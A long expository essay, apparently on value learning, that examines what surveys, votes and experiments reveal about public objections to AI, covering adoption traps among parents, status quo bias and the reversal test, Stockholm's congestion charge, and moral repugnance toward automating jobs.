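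The middle row of the table makes the trap look harder to escape. Students still asked to be paid $39 to leave TikTok when others might be leaving, perhaps because they would have enjoyed being among the few who still had it. An agreement to quit together might therefore fail unless somebody enforced it.

The averages are less certain than the exact dollar amounts suggest, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and they may be the people who minded leaving least. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% still said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The researchers also never carried out a campus-wide deactivation, because they had promised to do so only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and they never reached that number. Students in the Instagram and maps experiments put the chance of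 that at about 45% on average, so most probably didn't think the question was purely hypothetical.

### Parents, teenagers and AI

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for the same pattern in AI. Their two main experiments included 1,992 parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18 from the United States, Britain and Canada. The parents said how much they would pay for their teenager to have three months of a premium AI plan, which normally cost $60. They gave one answer for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. As in the story experiment, a random draw set the price. One in every hundred parents received the plan or the money.

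In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, the average offer rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI. Increasing that share from 20% to 80% raised the average offer by about $11, or more than 60%.

All of these parents read that AI improves students' writing while they use it. About half also read about a field experiment in which high-school students who had used AI for learning did nearly 20% worse on a later test without it. Parents who read about the experiment lowered their estimates of AI's effect on students' thinking by about 16 percentage points, compared with the parents who did not. But their average offer was $0.36 lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

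The warning did change parents' views of AI in schools. The researchers asked whether parents would prefer that no student could use AI and that all students learned as they had before. Of the parents who had not seen the warning, 44% said yes, compared with 57% of those who had. In all, 458 of the 993 parents preferred such a ban while letting their own teenager use AI.

A simple game can explain how a parent could do both. Suppose two families each decide whether their child will use AI for schoolwork. Getting ahead of the other child adds 3 to a family's payoff, falling behind subtracts 4, and using AI subtracts 2 because the child learns less. These numbers are only for illustration. In each cell, your family's payoff comes first.

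| | The other family does not use AI | The other family uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Your family does not use AI** | 0, 0 | −4, +1 |
| **Your family uses AI** | +1, −4 | −2, −2 |

If the other family doesn't use AI, you gain 1 by using it. If they do, you gain 2, since you get −2 instead of −4. So both families use AI and end up with −2 each, when they could have had 0 if neither used it. You would pay more for AI when the other family gets it, as in the experiment. A ban would be worth 2 to each family, but neither would keep a voluntary promise to do without AI.

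Suppose both families learn that the harm from lost learning is 2.5 rather than 2. They still use AI, and a ban is now worth 2.5 to each. This matches the parents' stronger support for a ban. But in the simple game, each family should also be willing to pay 0.5 less for AI, and the parents' offers hardly fell. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that another effect may have offset the expected fall. If AI weakens every student's skills, a parent may think their own child's skills matter less.

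A value learner watching your family would see you choose between the two rows of the table. It could correctly infer that you would rather use AI, given what the other family does. That choice wouldn't show that you want AI in schools, because a school without AI was never one of your options. A vote on a ban does include that option, so a parent can pay for AI and vote to ban it without contradiction.

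The experiment supports this account but doesn't prove it. Parents might have offered more because they took other families' use as a sign that AI works well. If so, hearing that more teenagers used AI should have improved their opinion of it and reduced their support for a ban. In two further experiments, with 200 and 674 parents, it had no clear effect on support for a ban or, in the larger one, on how good parents thought the product was. When the researchers asked the 458 parents for their reasons, the most common was social pressure, but only 20% gave it. Others said they limited their child's use, could not control it, or allowed it only outside schoolwork.

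The second experiment also weakens the first one's finding that information about harm leaves demand unchanged. None of its 999 parents read about the benefits, and the warning about harm cut the average offer by about $4.20, from $22.49. It also made parents respond less to what other teenagers were doing. A parent who hears only about harm may be willing to let their child fall a little behind.

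The sample is also limited because the researchers excluded people who didn't correctly answer a question about how the payment worked, about half of those who reached it. Most teenagers in the sample already used AI, so the offers were for a better version of something they had, whereas the question about a ban covered AI tools of any kind.

That question also had no money at stake, as in any poll. The Instagram results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Asked hypothetically, 57% of users willing to take part said they would prefer a world without Instagram, while 46% in the final sample would pay to switch it off on campus for four weeks. The two questions differ, but the comparison suggests that the opposition is real and that hypothetical answers overstate it somewhat.

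### Consumers and citizens

The game assumes that parents want the same things when they buy an AI plan and when they vote on a ban. In his 1981 essay *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, the philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that people often apply different standards to buying and voting, acting as consumers to get what they want for themselves and as citizens to get what they think is right for the community. He admitted to speeding while wanting the police to enforce the speed limit, and to buying drinks in disposable bottles while urging a state senator to outlaw them.

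Some of these examples fit the game well enough. One person who returns bottles barely reduces litter, but a law that binds everyone reduces it a lot, so someone with a single set of preferences could buy disposable bottles and still support the law. Sagoff's story about a corrupt judge is harder to explain this way. He saved $50 by fixing a couple of traffic tickets, then helped to vote the judge out. He says he felt contempt for the interests he was acting on, which is a more natural explanation than that he simply wanted other people to stop fixing tickets.

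Sagoff mainly objected to settling public questions by adding up what people would pay. Residents of Lewiston, New York, feared the radioactive waste buried near their homes. A speaker at a conference there suggested that the residents would choose to live near the site if they knew the facts and had a free market. Sagoff replied that such residents are making a claim about what is right, and that others should answer it with reasons, just as people consider economists' arguments for efficient policy without asking how much the economists would pay for it.

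Some economists think Sagoff's distinction between consumer and citizen is unnecessary. Raymond Kopp argued in *Environmental economics not dead but thriving*, his reply to Sagoff in *Resources*, that people's preferences can include ethical concerns about the state of society. On this view, a vote against AI in schools reveals a preference like any other. *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (1994) accepts many of Sagoff's arguments but not this distinction. It describes instead a conflict between values that a culture shares, since people value both consumption and nature.

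The disagreement matters for value learning. If Kopp is right, a learner given the options people had can, in principle, fit their purchases and votes with one set of preferences. If Sagoff is right, even perfect predictions of both would not show which the learner should act on. More data would not settle the question, so someone would have to decide whether to count the purchase of an AI plan or the vote to ban it. Defaulting to the purchases would also be a decision, and many voters would reject it.

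### Adults who use AI at work

None of these experiments shows how many adults are in a trap over AI at work. School grades are partly a ranking, so one student's gain can be another's loss, but work also produces things people want. In the game, whether workers are trapped therefore depends partly on how much value AI adds and who keeps it. Suppose a worker who uses AI loses 2 in skills, as in the table, but produces an extra 3 in value. If workers keep that value, each gets +1 when everyone uses AI, and there is no trap. If their employers keep all of it, the workers still get −2, and they may wish the technology didn't exist even though it makes their firms more productive. If an employer requires workers to use AI, their use shows little more than that they want to keep their jobs.

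A trap does not explain every user who objects. A Joliet resident can consistently vote against data centres and use a chatbot that runs on computers in another town, and she may be very glad that the chatbot exists. To tell her apart from someone in a trap, researchers would have to ask whether she would switch AI off for everyone, preferably with some money at stake.

Pressure from other people can also discourage AI use. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would pay to punish AI users. Some participants counted small pictures in a grid, such as frogs among broccoli, for a bonus of up to £1. Some of them could look up an AI's answer. A separate group of 491 British adults then received 40p each, which they could spend to destroy the bonuses of people who had got every answer right. Each penny spent destroyed 5p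 of a bonus, and the spender gained nothing.

The punishers destroyed about 10% of the bonuses of people who had no access to AI, and 36% of the bonuses of people who had used it on all five tasks. The average share destroyed rose with each additional task on which someone had used AI. People who claimed not to have used it lost slightly more than people who the punishers could see had not used it (11.5% against 9.7%), perhaps because the punishers did not believe the claim.

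The experiment shows that some disapproval of AI users goes beyond words, although destroying 36p cost only about 7p. It is weaker evidence of an objection to AI itself, because the researchers concluded that people were mostly punishing users they saw as lazy. People might have punished someone who copied the answers from a friend just as harshly, but the experiment didn't test this, since nobody got help from anything other than AI. Counting frogs also differs from most jobs because the whole point of the task was the effort.

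If colleagues react similarly, some workers will hide their use of AI or use it less than they would like. Many people in an office may therefore want AI even though few admit to using it. Likewise, many parents may not want AI even if everyone at their children's school uses it.

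## Status quo bias and the tests for it

Some people who vote against AI may just dislike change. Status quo bias is a preference for the present state only because it is the present state. If that is why residents vote against a data centre, their votes are weak evidence about data centres, and a value learner should correct for the bias before inferring anything else. But people can also have good reasons for liking their town as it is, so anyone who blames the bias needs a way to distinguish it from those reasons.

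### How researchers found the bias

For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, a student inherits money from a great-uncle and can put it into a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Other students read that much of the inheritance was already in one of these, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Among students who inherited money, 32% chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% of those who inherited the bonds and 21% of those who inherited one of the other investments. These groups were small (only 19 students inherited the bonds), but most of the other comparisons showed the same pattern.

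Across all the questions, if a share N of students picked an option when no option was the status quo, about 0.17 + 0.83 × N picked it when it was the status quo. An option that half the students would otherwise pick is therefore picked by about 59% when it is the status quo.

A bias of this size could not explain the vote in Joliet, where nearly 80% voted no. Solving 0.17 + 0.83 × N = 0.80 gives N = 0.76, so about three-quarters would have voted no even if neither option had been the status quo. This estimate is rough because the bias was measured in students answering hypothetical questions, not in voters. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real decisions, where people have habits and past commitments. But it would have to be more than three times as strong to turn an even split into an 80% no vote.

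Status quo bias seems to be real. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the original questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans and found the bias in three of the four. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes further evidence from a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the cheaper service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the reliable service. Some of this preference for existing service may be sensible, since a household that has already bought a generator has less reason to pay for reliability.

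A related finding is the endowment effect, in which people value something more once they own it. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About half should have wanted to swap, but around 90% kept what they had.

The effect also creates a gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked some students to imagine running a firm in an old building and to say how much extra rent they would pay to move to a newer, more convenient one. Others imagined already being in the newer building and said what discount they would need to move to the old one. In both cases the new landlord would cover the moving costs. As a share of the newer building's rent, the first group would pay 10.1% extra on average, while the second wanted 22.4% off. Similarly,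 residents might ask for much more to give up a quiet street than they would have paid to get one, which matters if a developer offers them compensation.

Bostrom and Ord accept that a student may simply have grown fond of her mug, and that this is not a mistake. They are concerned with people who wrongly judge that one option would have better consequences because it is the status quo.

### The reversal test

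Bostrom and Ord developed their test for a debate about using genetic engineering to make people more intelligent. Many people think the consequences would be bad overall, even if the procedure were safe. Most of them would also think it bad to make people less intelligent. They therefore seem to believe that human intelligence happens to be at about the best level.

The reversal test turns this into a general rule. If someone thinks that changing a parameter in one direction would have bad overall consequences, and that changing it in the other direction would too, they have to explain why no change would improve things. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. The reasoning is that a parameter can usually take many values, and small changes in both directions would make things worse at very few of them, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those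 few.

Suppose software does 10% of the teaching in a town's schools, the council proposes raising this to 30%, and a parent thinks the change would be bad overall. The next step in the test is to ask her about cutting the share to zero. If she would welcome that, she passes, because she doesn't favour the status quo. Many of the parents in the experiments on AI plans would pass this way, because they preferred that no student be able to use AI.

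If she opposes the cut as well, she has to explain why 10% is about right, beyond saying that it feels right. She might say that software is good for vocabulary drills, which fill about a tenth of lesson time, and that using it more would take time away from discussion with a teacher. If that is true, it is a good enough answer, because it explains why a change in either direction would do harm.

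Bostrom and Ord also consider four more general answers, one of which is transition costs. The parent could admit that 30% would be better in the long run but argue that the losses from switching would be too great. She would have to show that these losses are large, because they occur only once and the benefits continue. If each pupil loses two weeks of learning in the switch and then gains half a week every year, the gains make up for the loss after four years.

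She could also appeal to risk, but she would have to argue that the possible losses, weighted by probability, outweigh the possible gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since the results could also be better than expected. She would have some evidence, such as the field experiment that found harm to students who had learned with AI.

Evolutionary adaptation is a good reason to keep some features of the body as they are. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because natural selection would have removed worse ratios. Nothing similar set the share of teaching that software does. The closest equivalent would be teachers trying different shares for years and keeping what worked, but a share left over from an old budget has no such support.

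The last answer relies on person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. On this view, there may be no moral reason to create people with better lives instead of different people with worse ones. That could help an opponent of genetic engineering, but it offers the parent little help, because the pupils already exist.

### Reversing twice

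Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is for people who oppose a change in either direction and justify keeping the status quo with something like transition costs. In their example, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. Most people would want to use a safe gene therapy that permanently raises it by the same amount. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, so people seem to accept the higher intelligence they rejected when someone proposed it directly.

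The general version applies when someone thinks that raising and lowering a parameter would both be bad. Imagine that a natural factor is about to move the parameter one way, and ask whether people should intervene to keep it where it is. If so, imagine that the natural factor is later about to vanish, and ask whether they should undo the intervention. If not, there is a strong initial case for making the intervention even without the natural factor.

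For the schools, the parameter could be how much individual help each pupil gets. If illness left the town short of teachers, pupils would get less help, and the council might bring in AI tutors to make up for it. Should the council remove the tutors when the teachers recover? A parent who says yes is consistent, since she may accept AI tutors only when the alternative is no help. If a parent says no but would have opposed the tutors without the illness, she needs to explain why she now wants to keep them.

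She may have a good explanation, though. The test assumes that keeping the tutors after the illness would have the same consequences as introducing them without it. Bostrom and Ord think that already being used to the intervention would make little difference in the case of intelligence, but it could make a large difference in a school. After several years, teachers would know when to use the tutors and parents would know how to limit them.

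### Where the tests are less useful

Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they overlook one way of answering it.

The test can't be applied to a town with no data centres, because the town can't have fewer and so there is no opposite change to ask about. The argument from coincidence also fails at zero. Zero is the best amount of anything that does harm in every quantity, which is why nobody suspects people of status quo bias for wanting no lead in drinking water that already has none. A resident who wants no data centres may think they do harm in any number, so she need not be claiming that her town has reached the best number by chance.

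Choosing another parameter can get around this, but then the result depends on the choice. For example, a resident might oppose a data centre, welcome the conversion of an old factory into a park, and not want the town to use less electricity. She passes the test if the parameter is the amount of industrial land, but has to defend the present level if it is the town's electricity use.

The test also favors people who are good at giving reasons. If two residents have the same values, the one who speaks at public meetings for a living is more likely to pass. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) argues that people's inclination to keep things as they are probably has some adaptive value, whether or not they can explain it, though this doesn't show that any particular objection is right.

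### Attachment as something to learn

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. His view differs from the discussion so far, in which favouring what exists has looked like an error unless some other reason supports it. He thought people can value a thing for how much value it has, but also as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to them.

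Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate Cohen's view by imagining that Michelangelo could destroy his statue of David and use the material for an even better statue of Eve. On this view, we should keep David. Similarly, a bride may keep her wedding dress even if she could exchange it for a more beautiful one. A large enough gain can justify the loss, but people should still regret what they have lost.

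Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that if Cohen is right, status quo bias is sometimes rational. Nebel uses the term for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, even for a good reason. Someone who opposes both more and less of something can then answer the reversal test by saying that either change would destroy something valuable that exists now. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change may still outweigh the loss.

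The mere fact that something exists does not justify a preference for it. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road with no cost or confusion. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now. A valley or a school can be valuable in its own right, but nobody needs to cherish the convention of driving on the left.

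*Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen has turned a known bias into a principle. The objection has some force, because people with the bias would probably find the principle attractive even if it were false. But it doesn't refute the principle, just as parents' bias towards their own children doesn't show that they have no special reason to care for them.

If Cohen and Nebel are right, the pull towards the present in the model of choice has two parts, an error that a value learner should remove and an attachment that it should learn. Votes can't separate the two, but people's history with a thing might, because Pugh and colleagues argue that much of what ties people to a thing is the past they share with it. If Michelangelo had finished Eve a moment ago, replacing it with something better would seem much less objectionable than destroying David. By this standard, the students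 who kept their great-uncle's bonds had little justification, since they had no history with an imaginary portfolio. Someone who has walked in the same valley for thirty years has much more justification for wanting to keep it. The poll respondents who would rather leave land empty than have a data centre on it are harder to defend on Cohen's grounds, unless they valued the empty land itself.

### Stockholm before and after

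Another test for the bias is to change the status quo and see whether people change their minds. In January 2006, Stockholm began a trial that charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city. Just before the trial, 34% of people said they would probably or most likely vote to make the charge permanent, according to TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*. In a referendum that September, 53% voted to keep it, and by 2011 support was around 70%, as Eliasson (2014) reports in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*.

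Eliasson, who helped to design the scheme, compared six surveys from 2004 to 2011 and found that support for the charge had risen in all groups, while beliefs about its effects had changed little. Traffic across the ring had fallen by about 22% and queues had become much shorter, but the surveys suggest that support didn't rise mainly because people had expected the charge to fail and then saw it work. Self-interest also explained only a small part of the change. More than half of the change in attitudes seems to have gone unnoticed by the people whose attitudes changed, so asking them for their reasons afterwards would not have been very informative.

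Status quo bias could explain much of this, because the pull would have worked against the charge before the trial and for it once people were used to it. In the model of noisy choice with β = 1, let v be what the charge is worth to residents and s the pull towards the present. Then

before the trial: v − s = ln(0.34 ÷ 0.66) = −0.66

by 2011: v + s = ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30) = 0.85

These give v = 0.09 and s = 0.76. On this reading, residents were almost indifferent to the charge itself, and about 52% would have supported it if status quo bias had not affected them.

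The calculation assumes that nothing else changed, but newspaper coverage did. Before the trial, 39% of newspaper articles about the charge were negative and 3% were positive. Once the trial was running, 22% were negative and 42% were positive. Eliasson suggests that people may judge an unfamiliar policy by comparing it with something they already have a view on, so their opinion may depend on whether they think of a road toll or an environmental charge. The timing of the referendum also complicates a simple status quo explanation, because the city had switched the charge off before the vote, so people who voted yes were voting to bring it back.

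Experience doesn't always win people over. Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013, and its voters rejected it in an advisory referendum the next year. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* found that even there, support had risen after the charge began, and that support in the two cities later fell slightly after changes to the systems.

Opposition to new technologies often fades. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of coffee, which some countries once banned as an unacceptable drug. But such examples are easy to find partly because the technologies people accepted are the ones still around. Opposition to genetically modified food has lasted much longer in Europe. Shops in the United States began selling it in the 1990s, and in 2010 a survey for the European Commission still found far more opponents than supporters.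 This could reflect a settled value, or it could be that Europeans never had an equivalent of the Stockholm trial, since few had knowingly eaten such food.

### Getting used to it

Later acceptance is harder to interpret because people adjust their wishes to what they can get. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Nebel discusses an example by the philosopher Dale Dorsey in which Erin spends years trying to become a great dancer and fails. She takes up painting, trains herself to prefer it, and succeeds. She now prefers her life as a painter to the life of a great dancer, but Dorsey doesn't think her preference makes painting the better life for her.

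Dorsey's reason is that what is better for someone shouldn't depend on which option is more likely to happen. Nebel thinks this rule is too strict, because it would also exclude good reasons for keeping things as they are, such as transition costs. Nebel would ask whether Erin has good reasons for her new preference. It may be good for her to stop longing for the stage, but that gives her a reason to want the preference without making painting better than dancing. In more serious cases, such as Sen's example of a dominated housewife who has come to accept her situation, Nebel argues that the preference is irrational because there are strong reasons not to want to be dominated.

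Suppose a county approves a data centre over its residents' objections, and ten years later most of them support it. They may have wrongly expected their bills to rise. They may now favour the data centre because it is the status quo. Or they may have stopped minding a building they could not remove. Only the first explanation would show that the original objection was mistaken. The residents' earlier view was not neutral either, since they had adapted to living without a data centre. To decide which view to act on, a value learner would need some account of what is good for the residents as well as a record of what they preferred at each time.

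A constant bias can't explain a change in opinion while the status quo stays the same. Attitudes in Stockholm became more negative between the decision to hold the trial and its start, while there was still no charge. Opposition to a local data centre also rose sharply across Heatmap's polls, which kept the same wording, although presumably no data centre had been built near most respondents between polls. The bias might have grown stronger as more companies proposed sites and the prospect of losing something became more real. Changed beliefs are a simpler explanation, and the Pew surveys show that Americans' beliefs about data centres became more negative over roughly the same period.

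## Objections that better performance removes, and those it does not

Tests for status quo bias change what people already have. In another kind of test, researchers describe the technology as better, safer or cheaper than it is now, then ask people again whether they object. If a parent opposes an AI tutor because she expects it to get sums wrong, she should drop her objection when asked to assume it makes fewer mistakes than a teacher. If she still objects, she may be expressing a value, such as wanting a person to teach her child.

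Either result can mislead. A parent who drops her objection may still prefer a human teacher, just not enough to turn down a much better tutor. If she keeps it, she may be worried about something the description left out, such as teachers losing their jobs, or she may not believe the description.

### Jobs people would hand over

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, tested whether better performance would remove objections to AI in 940 occupations. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, who each read standard descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations. Participants said whether AI, given what it can do now, should assist the workers in each job or fully automate their core tasks. They then answered again while imagining AI that could outperform people at those tasks at a much lower cost.

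*People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, a 2026 article in SUFE Academic Newsletter, reports that 30% of the occupations studied had majority support for automation with current AI, and 58% did with better and cheaper AI. Support for AI that only assists workers had little room to grow, and rose from 94% to nearly 96%.

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is inherently wrong however well it performs. Participants responded to seven statements, including one about feeling betrayed on learning that the job involved AI, and the researchers averaged their answers into a score from 1 to 7. According to Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a job counted as repugnant to automate only if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average score was above 4, the midpoint.

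About 12% of the occupations met this standard. Clergy scored highest (5.91), followed by childcare workers (5.86) and marriage and family therapists (5.64). Administrative law judges and athletes also scored above 5.5, while file clerks scored 2.17.

The 12% figure depends partly on the size of the survey, which had only about 25 ratings per occupation. If ratings of a job typically vary by 1.5 points, the interval extends about 0.6 points either side of the average, so a job needs an average of about 4.6 to count as off limits. With 100 ratings per job, an average of 4.3 would be enough, and more jobs would probably qualify.

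The Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) summarises the research as suggesting that resistance comes from doubts about feasibility rather than ethical objections. That overstates the results. At first, 70% of the occupations lacked majority support for automation. If none lost support between the two questions, 40% of these (28% of all the occupations) gained a majority when the question described better and cheaper AI, while the other 60% still lacked one.

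Most of the jobs that still lacked a majority were not among the repugnant 12%. They included bakers, sports medicine physicians and nuclear reactor operators. Participants may have thought about what would happen to the bakers. They may also have worried about reactor accidents, since the description promised better and cheaper work but did not mention safety.

Friis and Riley found that the jobs people resist giving to AI tend to pay more and are disproportionately held by White and female workers. Protecting those jobs could increase economic and racial inequality while reducing inequality between men and women. This is a reason to be careful about acting on the objections, but it doesn't show that they are insincere.

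The survey did not ask people about automating their own jobs. In the SUFE Academic Newsletter article, Riley warns that people may be less comfortable once automation starts, because more will be at stake for them. The 58% is therefore a better guide to what people think about automating other people's jobs than to how they would vote on automating their own.

### Opponents who would not change their minds

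Psychologists have reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues report four studies of whether people object to AI for moral reasons. They began with American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, which used as much moral language about AI as about vaccines and genetically modified organisms.

They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents gave answers that psychologists associate with moral conviction. They said that they would still object if the technology proved safe and beneficial, that even a small amount of use would be wrong, and that it would be wrong everywhere, including in places where people accept it.

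In the last study, the researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days after the surveys to do a task in which using AI would benefit them. Another version of the paper describes it as a grading task. People whose moralization scores had been one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less.

People often discount objections because stating them requires no sacrifice. These participants gave up a benefit, and their scores were recorded before the task, so using AI during it could not have caused the scores. A third factor could still explain both the scores and the refusals. For example, people who have had bad experiences with AI may moralize it more and also expect it to grade badly. The study also does not show that participants would have refused however large the benefit, since the one on offer was presumably modest.

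### How the two findings fit together

Friis and Riley counted occupations with majority support for automation, whereas Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues counted people and looked only at those who were opposed. If 44% of people oppose a use and most of them would never change their minds, those permanent opponents make up more than 22% of everyone. If 6% oppose it, the group that would never change its mind could be as small as 3%. In either case, a majority could still support automating the job.

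Average repugnance scores can also hide such a group. If a fifth of people give a job the maximum score of 7 and everyone else gives it 2.5, the average is 3.4. The job could then count as morally permissible to automate even though one person in five thinks it should never be automated.

The surveys also covered different topics. Friis and Riley's list included cashiers and conveyor operators, jobs that few people have moral views about. An earlier version of the moralization paper covered four uses of AI, and in three of them (art, companionship and legal work) most opponents disregarded risks and benefits. Artists and therapists were also among Friis and Riley's off-limits jobs, so the two papers' findings roughly agree where they overlap.

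The studies may also disagree partly because they asked different questions. Friis and Riley changed the description and asked again. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked opponents whether they would change their minds, which people may not be good at predicting. Someone may say that nothing could make her accept AI therapy, then accept it when her son needs help and the waiting list is a year long. Asking the same people both kinds of question about the same uses would show how often such predictions are wrong.

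A value learner can't use either headline figure as it stands. If it assumed that all objections would disappear as AI improved, it would be wrong about a minority of people on most issues and a majority on some. It would also be wrong about many of the people who currently don't want AI to do a clerk's job if it assumed that all objections were permanent.

### What people say would change their minds

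Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people about ten possible uses of AI, five per person. Participants said whether each should be developed, why, and what would change their answer. About 83% wanted an AI for IT support, but only 38% wanted an AI elementary school teacher.

The researchers had a language model sort the reasons into cost-benefit reasons, such as saving time, and rule-based reasons, such as the claim that only humans should do something. About 91% of the reasons about IT support included costs or benefits. Rule-based reasons were most common for the teacher, at 30%. People who gave rule-based reasons were less willing to see a system developed and more confident in their answers.

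Hardly anyone said that nothing would change their mind. The paper gives the share as 0.02%, which would be less than one of the 985 answers, so the true figure is probably about 2%. This does not necessarily contradict the moralization surveys, because Mun and colleagues asked people to complete a sentence stating a condition, so most people supplied one. An opponent who would accept an AI teacher only "if there were no human teachers left" has named a condition without conceding much.

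Many conditions had nothing to do with how well the system works. About 53% of the answers mentioned how the system functions, and 42% mentioned effects on society, such as lawyers losing work. Among people who rejected a use, effects on society were the most common concern. Telling them that AI has become better and cheaper might strengthen their objection, because firms would have more reason to replace their lawyers with it.

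The line between rules and forecasts is also not always clear. One participant insisted on a human teacher because AI "would lack empathy". This is partly a prediction about AI, so evidence could change it, even though it sounds like a principle.

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated how acceptable they found uses of AI from a list of 100, and marked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. Together, these five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in the uses' average ratings, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%.

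Their model for uses by organisations shows why better performance is sometimes not enough. It predicts an average rating of about 2.2 out of 7 for a hypothetical use that 60% of people call risky, 50% beneficial, 30% dishonest and 80% unnatural, and that 50% think reduces accountability. If everyone came to see the use as beneficial and free of risk, the prediction would rise to 3.7, still below the neutral point of 4. If only 20% of people had called the use unnatural, the same change would raise the prediction from 3.8 to 5.3.

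These figures come from comparing different uses, so they don't prove that changing people's minds about one quality would change the rating. People may also decide they dislike a use and then choose the answers that fit. When the researchers gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation. The two groups largely agreed about which uses were risky, but much less about which were beneficial.

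A job title may be too broad for any of these questions. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they would give to generative AI. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A survey only about automating lecturers would miss that this academic would use AI for part of the work.

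Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the word "AI" has no settled meaning. People use it for methods, particular models, apps, data centres and imagined future machines, often without noticing that they have switched. Posters at protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. A protester who says that no improvement would make AI acceptable may be thinking of the companies that sell it, and a more accurate chatbot would not address that objection.

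They go further and argue that policies meant to govern "AI" must fail if the word does not refer to a unified class of technologies. This seems too strong, because lawmakers can name something narrower. New York's pause on permits applies to data centres of 50 megawatts or more, and applying it does not require a definition of AI. A value learner could likewise record an objection to a particular system doing a particular task for a particular owner.

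### Gut feelings and protected values

Even when the target is clear and people still object after every improvement, there is disagreement about what this shows. Some psychologists think the objection reveals an intuition that people justify afterwards. Jonathan Haidt made this argument about moral judgment in general in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). The earlier version of the moralization paper applies it to AI and concludes that moral attitudes come first and shape what people later say about the technology's effects.

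One piece of evidence is that people who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons, even though most opponents said practical results would not change their minds. Another is that a single underlying factor best explained people's moral attitudes across different uses of AI. People who objected morally to AI art, for instance, were also more likely to object to AI companions, although the risks are quite different.

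This evidence is consistent with the objections coming from gut feelings, but doesn't establish that they do. A single factor can't show whether the feeling or the principle came first. Someone who concluded after careful thought that machines should not take over human relationships or creative work would also object to both uses. People who object on principle can also have good reasons to argue in practical terms. A resident who opposes a data centre on principle may talk about noise at a council meeting because the council has rules about noise.

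*It's OK to be biased towards humans* makes a similar point about artists. Its author thinks the legal complaints about training data are not the central issue, and doubts that artists would be happy to be replaced by an AI trained only on lawfully acquired work. The essay openly defends a preference for humans. On this account, the artists' stated reasons are incomplete, but there is a value behind them.

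Information can also change people's moral judgments of AI. In an experiment that Scientific American describes, some people read a short explanation of how an image generator learns from a large set of existing art. They judged its images less morally acceptable than other participants did, but no less attractive. This suggests that their moral judgments depended partly on how the generator was trained, and not only on the pictures.

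Other psychologists would call at least some of these objections protected values. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term in *Protected Values* (1997) for values that people refuse to trade for anything else, particularly money. Someone who refuses to sell her vote at any price hasn't necessarily miscalculated its worth. On this view, we should expect that even a large benefit won't move an opponent, and her refusal is no sign that she has stopped thinking.

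Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that people can object to someone even considering trading a life for money. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay to save a boy's life or spend the money on other things the hospital needed. They thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even if he eventually saved the boy. When he instead had to choose between two boys who needed the same organ, they thought better of him for taking his time.

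In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), the economist Alvin Roth describes how such attitudes affect markets. He calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others think they should not be allowed to. Selling a kidney is one example. Another is selling horse meat for human consumption, which California voters banned in 1998. Roth advises people who design markets to take repugnance as seriously as they take technical limits.

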